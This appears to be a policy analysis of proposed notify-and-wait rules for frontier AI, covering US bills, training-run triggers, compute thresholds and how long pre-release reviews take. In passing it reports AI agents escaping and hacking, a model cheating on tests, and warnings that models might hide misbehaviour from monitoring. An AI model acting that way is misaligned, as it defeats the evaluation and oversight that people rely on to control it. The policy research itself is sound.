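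The order's ban on licensing and preclearance reflects a wider preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vice President Vance praised that administration policy on the day of the September accord, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Someone with that view may see little difference between a licence and a 30-day objection window, since both let an official stop a product.

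Two further reasons for avoiding a wait are inferences, because the sponsors and governors did not cite them. One is a shortage of expert staff. California and Illinois send their reports to emergency-management agencies, and New York had to create a new office inside its financial regulator. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. An agency without enough experts to judge a report can still store it, but can't make good use of a 30-day window.

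The other is the limited reach of a state. Developers usually release a model across the country at once. If California alone imposed a 30-day wait, a company would have to delay the release everywhere or shut out Californians for a month, and it could argue in court that one state was controlling a national market. Reporting duties avoid most of this conflict because a company can publish one report that satisfies several states. The difficulty of imposing a wait in one state also gives its supporters a reason to seek one from Congress.

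## Proposals to make AI developers wait, or to let government stop them

Members of Congress have proposed both parts of a notify-and-wait rule for frontier AI, a waiting period and a government power to stop a model, but usually in separate bills. One Senate bill would make developers give the government access to a model three weeks before release, but would not let anyone block the release. The FRONTIER Act in the House would let the government stop a model, but would not make developers wait. A Senate bill from 2024 came closest to combining the two, but it expired at the end of the Congress in which it was introduced. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

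### A wait without an objection

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or S.5061, on 21 July. The bill would require a company to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. Operators of critical infrastructure could also use a secure NSA facility to test how the model might affect their systems.

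Suppose a company gives the NSA access to a model on 11 May and plans to release it on 1 June. On 25 May the testers find that the model can take control of the pumps at water plants. The NSA can send the company voluntary security guidance, but the company may still release the model unchanged on 1 June. It may also do so if the testers haven't finished. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), calls the scheme "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" and notes that the bill does not address unfinished tests and has no process for settling disputes over test results.

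The 21 days would still help, because the water companies in this example would have a week to secure their pumps. But a week may be too short to fix old industrial equipment, and the bill gives nobody the power to ask for more time.

A company that fails to give access would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model is on the market without the NSA's guidance ($36.5 million over a full year), and the bill sets no maximum. Before suing, the Attorney General must notify the company and give it seven days to comply, which it can do by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A developer could therefore skip the wait, sell the model until the notice arrived, comply within the seven days and pay nothing. If the developer had published the model's weights, withdrawing the model would not remove copies that others had already downloaded.

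S.5061 covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. It has no compute threshold. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would design the tests that show which capabilities count. The board would have to meet within 120 days of the bill becoming law, but it would have no deadline for finishing the tests. The bill does not delay the duty to give access, so developers would at first have to guess whether the law covered their models.

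The Risk Board could not stop a release. Warner's summary, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), describes it as an advisory committee. Its members would include government officials and outside experts, some from AI companies, and its other main task would be to recommend good practice.

A second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would lengthen the period of access before release to 45 days and create an AI Safety Board. This would double the wait, but it would add a power to object only if the board could refuse a release rather than just advise on it.

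A Republican objection blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 29 September. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would continue to press for it. A single objection is enough to stop a bill when a senator asks to pass it by unanimous consent, so such a defeat is little evidence of how many senators would vote against it.

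### A ban that ends when the developer complies

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create an evaluation programme for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit information to the department and could not deploy a new model until they had complied with its requirements, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Sen Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

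The ban in this bill depends on what the developer has done, not on a fixed period. A developer that handed over everything the department required might be free to deploy the next day, before anyone had read the material. The department could lengthen the process by asking for more material, as the FDA does with medical devices, but a developer that had met every request would be in compliance even if its model looked dangerous.

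The two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### A power to stop without a wait

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in July. It turns one part of their earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

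The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a "large" developer as one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would have to register with the Department of Commerce before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. But the registration covers only the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, not its models, and the company doesn't have to wait after filing it.

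As in California, the report on a model's risks is due only "before, or concurrently with" deployment.

The power to stop a model is much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, its deployment or the developer's own use of it after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model likely to steal $500 million from a bank would fall below the threshold. The bill covers much the same kinds of incident as California's law.

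The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 June | The order takes effect |
| 13 June | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 13 July | If the company waited until then, last day for the Secretary to rule on the order after the hearing |
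| 18 July | The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless the Secretary has issued a final order |
| 15 October | A final order issued on 17 July lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |

If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days after the ruling to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. After missing that deadline, the Secretary could not issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. Each renewal of a final order also requires a new finding. If the Secretary does not act, the company may therefore proceed once an order expires, whereas an FDA hold on a clinical trial lasts until the agency lifts it. A drafter who wants to protect companies from an indefinite ban may prefer the FRONTIER Act's approach, but it requires a department that can meet its deadlines.

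Companies would have little access to the courts during the first 45 days. Until the Secretary issued a final order, they could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and the order would normally stay in force during the case. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, a hundred times the minimum fine in S.5061.

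### How the Secretary would learn of a danger

The Secretary could probably act before a release, because the bill's definition covers an "impending" risk as well as a present one, but would need to know about the danger in time.

The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessor could see the company's unredacted records and would report at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Large developers would also send the department regular summaries of the risks from internal use, similar to those they already submit in California.

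These provisions are the best answer to the objection that a power to stop is useless without early notice. An assessor inside a laboratory might spot a danger months before the government would receive notice of a release. But the bill doesn't require the assessor to examine each model before release. It also wouldn't require a developer with $4 billion in revenue to have an assessor at all, though its model could be just as capable.

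The FRONTIER Act also covers earlier stages of a model's development and use than S.5061 does. The Secretary could suspend a training run or stop a company's staff from using a model. But developers would not have to tell the government that a particular run was about to start.

### Objections to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act emerged from the broader draft after safety advocates had criticised that draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that one group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, while the FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules has no end date.

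The ban covers state requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risks. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ban's targets. The ban also covers state rules that require a developer to obtain "approval" before releasing a model or to provide access for an outside evaluation. That wording would probably cover a state notify-and-wait rule, so the bill could stop states from imposing a wait while creating no federal one.

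In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, more than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, set out their minimum demands for a federal law (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of states' right to go further. The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for audits and partly meets the one for standards, since an official at the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, but it would not preserve states' right to go further. The organisations also called for more examination of models before deployment, but not for a fixed waiting period or a power to object.

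Besides giving AI companies a single set of rules, the bill would limit how the federal government could restrict their models. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders. The administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to one model. A similar demand based on imminent catastrophic risk would have to follow the bill's procedure, which includes written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date. If it didn't, the company could ask a court to block it.

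### The 2024 bill that nearly joined both halves

On 19 December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, S.5616. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, headed by an under secretary.

Anyone seeking to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would first have had to test it, using an evaluation that the office designed, and send the office a written notice with the results. The under secretary could have started a review, but would have had to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the review found that the company had not done enough to reduce the model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, the under secretary could have prohibited deployment. Anyone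 who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

The bill provided for notice, a review period and a power to object, but it did not expressly require the company to wait. Its ban covered only models that the under secretary had already prohibited. Under a literal reading, a company could have deployed a model the day after filing its notice, although the bill called the process a "pre-deployment review". The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this gap with regulations on timing.

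The bill also did not say what would happen if the under secretary missed the deadline or chose not to start a review. The wording of the ban suggests that the developer could have deployed in either case. A drafter could settle both points in one sentence by forbidding deployment for a fixed period and allowing it afterwards unless the under secretary had objected.

The under secretary had 90 days for the review and another five to notify the company, so a prohibition could have arrived on day 95. A company that had to wait only 90 days could therefore have deployed before the objection arrived, as once happened with a medical device.

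A company could have asked the office for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. The office or the Secretary would then have had another 90 days to decide. For a developer that replaces its models every few months, a successful appeal might have come too late to matter commercially.

The sponsors wanted to limit the bill to extreme risks. The office could require tests only for the five named dangers, so a model's ability to evade its developer's control was not a separate ground for objection. The duty to notify also did not cover internal use, because "deploy" meant giving access to people outside the company. *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct.

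### Talks in the Senate and proposals from industry

In September 2026 the power to block a model came up again in talks among senators, including the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let companies challenge a block in court.

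The talks faltered within weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* reported disagreements over how far the bill should go. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, described the negotiations as stalled and doubted that a bill would appear before the November election.

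Industry has suggested giving the job to a private body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that an industry-funded organisation review models for up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding also describe a proposal from leading AI companies for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with the industry.

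Such a body could pay enough to hire experts that a government agency would struggle to attract. But companies would fund the organisation that judges them, and the 30 days would be only a maximum, as in the June executive order. FINRA has authority because the law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join it. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked a review could leave the organisation and release its model anyway.

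### What the bills leave blank

S.5061 and the FRONTIER Act would come close to a notify-and-wait rule if Congress passed both. The NSA would have 21 days with a model, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order before those days were up. S.5061 has the NSA send guidance to the company, so Congress would still need to require the agency to pass its findings to the Secretary. Even then, the Secretary could act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, so an unfinished test or a refusal to answer questions would not be enough to delay a release.

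Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before then.

The table compares the three bills on the choices that anyone writing a notify-and-wait rule has to make. None of the bills requires notice before a training run.

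| Design choice | S.5061 (2026) | FRONTIER Act (2026) | S.5616 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Putting a model on the market | Registration before developing or operating frontier models; no event for each model | Deployment outside the company |
| Contents of the notice | Access to the model and its weights | The company's name, offices, owners and contacts | Results of an evaluation that the government designed |
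| Length of the window | 21 days | Blank | 90 days for the review, but no express duty to wait |
| Grounds for objection | Blank | Imminent catastrophic risk | Insufficiently reduced risks to national security in five named areas |
| Default outcome | Blank on unfinished tests; in effect, go | Blank for releases; an order lapses unless the Secretary acts | Blank |
| Secrecy | Limits on what researchers may publish about tests | Redactions for trade secrets and security | The office would write the procedures |
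| Appeal | Blank, except for disputes over registration | A hearing, then a federal court | A second review, or an appeal to the Secretary |

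## Choosing the event that starts the clock

A notify-and-wait rule could require developers to give notice before training a model, before their own staff use it, before releasing it to others, or before making a major change to it. Notice before training lets a regulator prevent nearly every harm, but there is no model to test yet. If notice comes just before release, the regulator can test the model, but someone may already have stolen a copy, or the model may already have done damage inside the company.

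### A hypothetical run

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 200,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. Each chip performs 10^15 operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so the whole run takes about 1.7 × 10^27 operations. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, the run costs $9.6 million a day, or $960 million in total.

These assumptions describe a large but feasible run. Nvidia's B200 chip has a peak speed of a little over 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the example assumes the company achieves slightly less than half of the peak. The run is also affordable. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $109 million a day. The run would cost about 9% of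 that daily amount. The $2 price is the least certain figure, and at $4 the daily cost would double.

The hypothetical run is much larger than most recent ones. It uses more than 17 times as many operations as most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that those models had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article.

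Training starts on 1 March and ends on 8 June. Post-training ends on 8 July, staff start using the model on 9 July, and customers get it on 7 September. The company plans a 1 December release of a version with further training in operating computers.

| Trigger | Date of the event | What is known by then | What a regulator can still prevent | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
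| Before the training run | 1 March | Planned compute, data and security, and a forecast of the model's abilities | Nearly every harm, including theft of the weights | Split the run, or continue from an older model |
| Before internal use | 9 July | Test results for the finished model | Harm from staff use and from release, but not theft during training | Call the use "testing", or use unfinished versions |
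| Before release | 7 September | Test results and two months' experience of internal use | Harm from customers' use, and the spread of published weights | Keep the model in-house, or give it to chosen partners as a "preview" |
| Before a major change | 1 December | The record of public use, and tests of the new version | Only the harm that the change would add | Make many small changes, or add tools and computing time without retraining |

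### Models that stay inside the company

Release is the easiest of these events to define, because outsiders can see it. But a rule that starts at release doesn't cover anything a company does with the model before then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

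Some strong models are never released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one, the unreleased "Model 2" in Anthropic's August 2026 report. It scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's December charts show three more internal models, from August, September and November, and 凤凰网 notes that the November model is well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If the clock started at release, a regulator would have received no information about any of these four models.

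Internal use can also harm people outside the company. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) links an unreleased OpenAI model to hacks by the company's escaped agents. It also reports that Washington's voluntary 30-day review seems to limit staff use of a model while the government evaluates it. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment.

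An internal-use trigger is difficult to apply because developers have to use a model to test it. A workable rule would exempt a named testing team working on isolated computers and count any other use by staff or by the company's AI agents. It would also have to cover unfinished versions. Otherwise, the company in the example could use a mid-May version for its own research and say that the model did not exist yet.

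### What a developer can forecast before training

A company that spends $960 million on a training run has already tried to predict the result. Caputo (2025) explains the usual method in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. It uses "scaling laws", which are observed patterns in how a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls as its compute and data increase. A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the large run.

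Forecasts of loss can be quite accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) tested one on a large public run by Marin, an open AI research project. The researchers based the forecast on four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one, and committed to it before the next result arrived. Over the next 14 measurements, its average error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for Marin's own scaling law. The loss had fallen to about 2.25 by the last measurement, so the error was roughly 1%. But the run crashed about 15% of the way through, so the forecast of its final loss was never tested. On the hypothetical run's timetable, the researchers would have made the forecast on day 4 and checked it only up to day 15.

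Regulators care about abilities, which are harder to predict than loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used measurements from a partly trained model that track its later scores on reasoning tests. The method could forecast these measurements at about four times the compute spent so far in pretraining, but only about twice in post-training. If it worked as well on the hypothetical run, the company could make a useful forecast on day 25 for the end of pretraining. That is a big assumption, because the model in the experiment was small and the tests did not cover dangers such as help with a pathogen.

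A developer can also forecast a new model's capabilities by extending the trend from its earlier models, though this works only for ordinary steps. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's analysis of its own models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 came within about one point of the earlier trend, or roughly a month's progress, but Mythos Preview was well above it. The pace of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores had risen almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two before, with the change occurring in April 2024. A forecast made that spring from older models would have been too low.

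A regulator also cannot rely on asking an AI model to check a company's forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found that language models predicting the later scores of a single run did no better overall than repeating the latest score.

Outsiders have little data for testing forecasts about leading models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record and found no training compute figure for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. A notice before training would help fill this gap, since a regulator could compare each company's forecast with later test results and learn whose forecasts to trust. Until then, a forecast can indicate roughly how large a step the company is planning, but can't rule out a dangerous ability.

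### What compute thresholds miss

By McCandlish's figures, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those figures already include post-training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so counting later training more fully would not bring those models within the rule. A reply points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

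Compute thresholds miss gains from later training because they count operations regardless of what each achieves. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, can make a model much more capable without any change to its pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of figures from Anthropic, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 with almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137.

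Training thresholds also leave out the computing power used to run a model, as Ansari pointed out. The company in the example could launch its model with a limit of one minute per task, then raise the limit to a week and let a thousand copies work together. The training compute would stay at 1.7 × 10^27, though the model could do far more.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

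Legislators could use loss itself as the threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the testing organisation METR who considered perplexity much better than compute alone, since developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so their figures are not directly comparable, as oaoage notes. Legislators would first need a standard test, and companies could only forecast their loss before training.

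Spending is easier to check. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. These thresholds identify companies, so a rule would still have to say which of their training runs need a notice. A sensible rule would use spending to identify large developers, then require notice for any run that exceeds a compute threshold or that the developer expects to match its best existing model. A developer could understate its expectations, but later test results would reveal if it did so repeatedly.

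California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions, including the one that sets its threshold, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Splitting a run or continuing an old one

Suppose the law requires notice for any single training run above 10^26 operations. A company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then continues training it in four more rounds of the same size. The finished model has used 4.5 × 10^26 operations, but no notice is required because no single round exceeded 10^26. The company could also train separate models on different subjects and merge them, or use a large model's answers to train a smaller one whose own training compute is modest.

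A compute threshold should count all the compute that went into a model, including earlier versions and any models whose output it learned from. SB 53 partly does this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. But once a model passes a cumulative threshold, every minor update to it does too, so the law needs a second threshold for the compute added since the last notice.

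The rule also has to count planned compute. The hypothetical run passes 10^25 operations after 14 hours and 10^26 on its sixth day, so a duty triggered only at the threshold would begin after training had started. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer shows how to avoid this. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it covers a person who has started training and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. A company could still declare a small run and extend it later, so the rule should require an updated notice before the run exceeds its declared size.

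Regulators would find hidden runs more easily if they knew how a company used all its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how developers allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. An inspector could then ask about any month of heavy compute use that had no matching notice.

### Two notices for one model

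No single date gives regulators both a model to test and a chance to prevent most harms, so a drafter could require a short notice before training and a fuller one before internal use. American drug law already requires one filing before human trials and another before sale.

If each window lasted 30 days, the company in the example would file its short notice by 30 January. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a developer could report at this stage, including the expected dates, compute and abilities, the security measures, and who will test the model. The company should already have this information, so the notice would add little work. Officials could check whether the expected abilities fit the planned compute and data, and could book testers for June and July.

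The regulator could also object to weaknesses it can see before the model exists, such as poor protection for the weights. Anthropic has voluntarily chosen to delay training for similar reasons. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on moving the next model's pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. The first review has to cover security because a thief can copy the weights from the first days of training.

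The company would file the fuller notice on 8 July, with test results for the finished model. Its testing team could keep testing the model, but other staff would have to wait until 7 August before using it. The September release could still stay on schedule. If the first filing covered only internal use, the company would file a supplement by 8 August stating who would get the model and what safeguards would apply. Publishing the weights should always require a separate review, because nobody can undo publication.

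The December version would need a new notice if it exceeded the limit on added compute, gained powerful new tools or a much larger computing budget per task, or scored above the range given in the July filing. For routine updates, the company could agree a plan with the regulator in advance, as makers of AI-enabled medical devices can.

The main alternative is a single full review before release, which would mean fewer filings and a simpler law. It would suit a legislature worried mainly about what customers might do with a model. But it would let the company in the example use its model internally without review for two months, or indefinitely if it never released the model.

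## Setting the length of the review

The 30-day windows in the hypothetical company's timetable were only an assumption. A drafter can work out a better length from the time a competent review takes, the number of notices, and the cost of a day's delay. The evidence so far suggests that a regulator could review many models in about two weeks each but would need about two months for the hardest cases.

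### How long outside testing takes

The best guide to review times is the testing that developers already invite before a release. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and, three weeks later, to Claude Opus 5.5 for the same length of time. The other entries in the table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model and spot-checked the results, so individual figures may be wrong. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

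| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began seven days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
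| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days each |

These figures show how much time testers got, which may be less than they needed. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment, because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

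*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that testers with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. They may therefore miss a dangerous ability. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says substantially novel systems often need at least the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice recommends. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5 came close to 20 business days. METR received access to it four weeks before its release.

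Some problems take longer to solve than any of these periods. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was difficult to measure because it often cheated on tests. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

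METR also warned that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring. Checking for this requires deep access to internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. METR's deeper assessments took much longer, running from February to March and from August to October 2026 (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but still reported significant uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence. This kind of work won't fit into the review of a single model, so a regulator should do it continuously at each company.

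Testing will probably get slower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. If a model can work for a week on one task, a single test may take at least a week, unless the model works much faster than a person.

Twenty business days of testing take 28 calendar days. If reviewers also need a week to read the notice and set up secure access, and ten days to hear the company's reply and write a decision, a full review takes 45 days. The 21 days in Senator Warner's bill include only about 15 business days, and testing would use all of them.

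Reviewers also need guaranteed access to the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) cited reports that the UK institute would not get to test new models from either company. The review period should therefore start only once the regulator can use the model.

### How many reviewers the regulator needs

METR published its summary for Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Summaries for three more Anthropic models followed on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. If those dates roughly match the releases, the models came out 84, 21 and 48 days apart, an average of 51. At that pace, one company would release about seven models a year and three would release about 21, so 24 full notices a year is a plausible number for a regulator to expect.

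Under Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average number of cases open at any time equals the number of new cases per day multiplied by the average number of days each case stays open. A regulator that receives 24 notices a year and keeps each open for 45 days would have about three open at a time (24/365 × 45).

A team that handles one notice at a time and spends 45 days on each can close about eight a year. Three teams could close 24, the number that arrive each year, but only if each notice came in just as a team became free. In practice, two companies will sometimes file in the same week, and a team can't recover time it spent idle in a quiet month, so with three teams the queue would tend to grow. Four teams would be busy 75% of the time.

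Even four teams may be too few. The table uses Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes notices arrive at random and review times vary widely around 45 days.

| Teams | Share of time busy | Notices that must wait for a team | Average wait, over all notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Nearly all, eventually | Keeps growing |
| 4 | 75% | 51% | 23 days |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 5 days |
| 6 | 50% | 10% | 1–2 days |

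The waits would be roughly half as long if every review took exactly 45 days, and they would be longer if rival companies often filed at the same time. Either way, a regulator with a 45-day window and a 45-day review has no time to spare if a notice has to wait for a team. It needs a fifth team, a longer window or shorter reviews for easy cases.

A queue shows up in the number of open cases before it appears in the usual statistics. Agencies tend to report the average time for finished reviews, which leaves out the cases that are stuck. If staff clear the easy notices first, that average can improve while the backlog grows. By Little's law, if the number of open notices rises from three to six and companies still file 24 a year, the average review is heading towards 91 days. The regulator should also publish how long the oldest notice has waited for a team. The EPA's backlog of new chemicals,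 most of them overdue, shows how far a queue can grow when companies must keep waiting after the regulator misses its deadline.

More teams would be cheap compared with the delays they prevent. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. If a government team cost the same, five teams would cost $25 million a year, or about $1 million per notice. A government team might well cost more, because it would need security clearances and computing power for tests. But leaving the hypothetical company's cluster idle for about half a day would also cost $5 million.

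Finding the experts may be harder than paying them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the US government use federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. The article accepts that another assessor would add time, but a regulator could call on such centres when several notices arrive together.

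### What a day of delay costs

At $9.6 million a day, leaving the hypothetical company's whole cluster idle for a 30-day review would cost $288 million, or 30% of the cost of the run. A company would rarely need to lose that much, because it can file the short pre-training notice while it is still building the cluster or using the chips for something else.

| When the company files for a 1 March start | What the cluster does during the review | Cost of idle chips |
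|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Nothing for 30 days | $288 million |
| 1 March | Other useful work on 80% of the chips | $58 million |
| 14 February | Nothing for the last 15 days | $144 million |
| 30 January | Construction or other work until 1 March | None |

The calculation assumes the company loses nothing when its chips do other work. If it would rather have used them for the new model, it does lose something, but much less than the cost of leaving them idle.

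An unexpected delay costs more per day than a planned one. Suppose the company files on 30 January and the regulator pauses the review for ten days on 27 February. By then the cluster is ready and the company has no other plans for it, so the company could lose up to $96 million. For this kind of notice, a reliable 45-day review would be better for most companies than a 30-day review that the regulator often extends.

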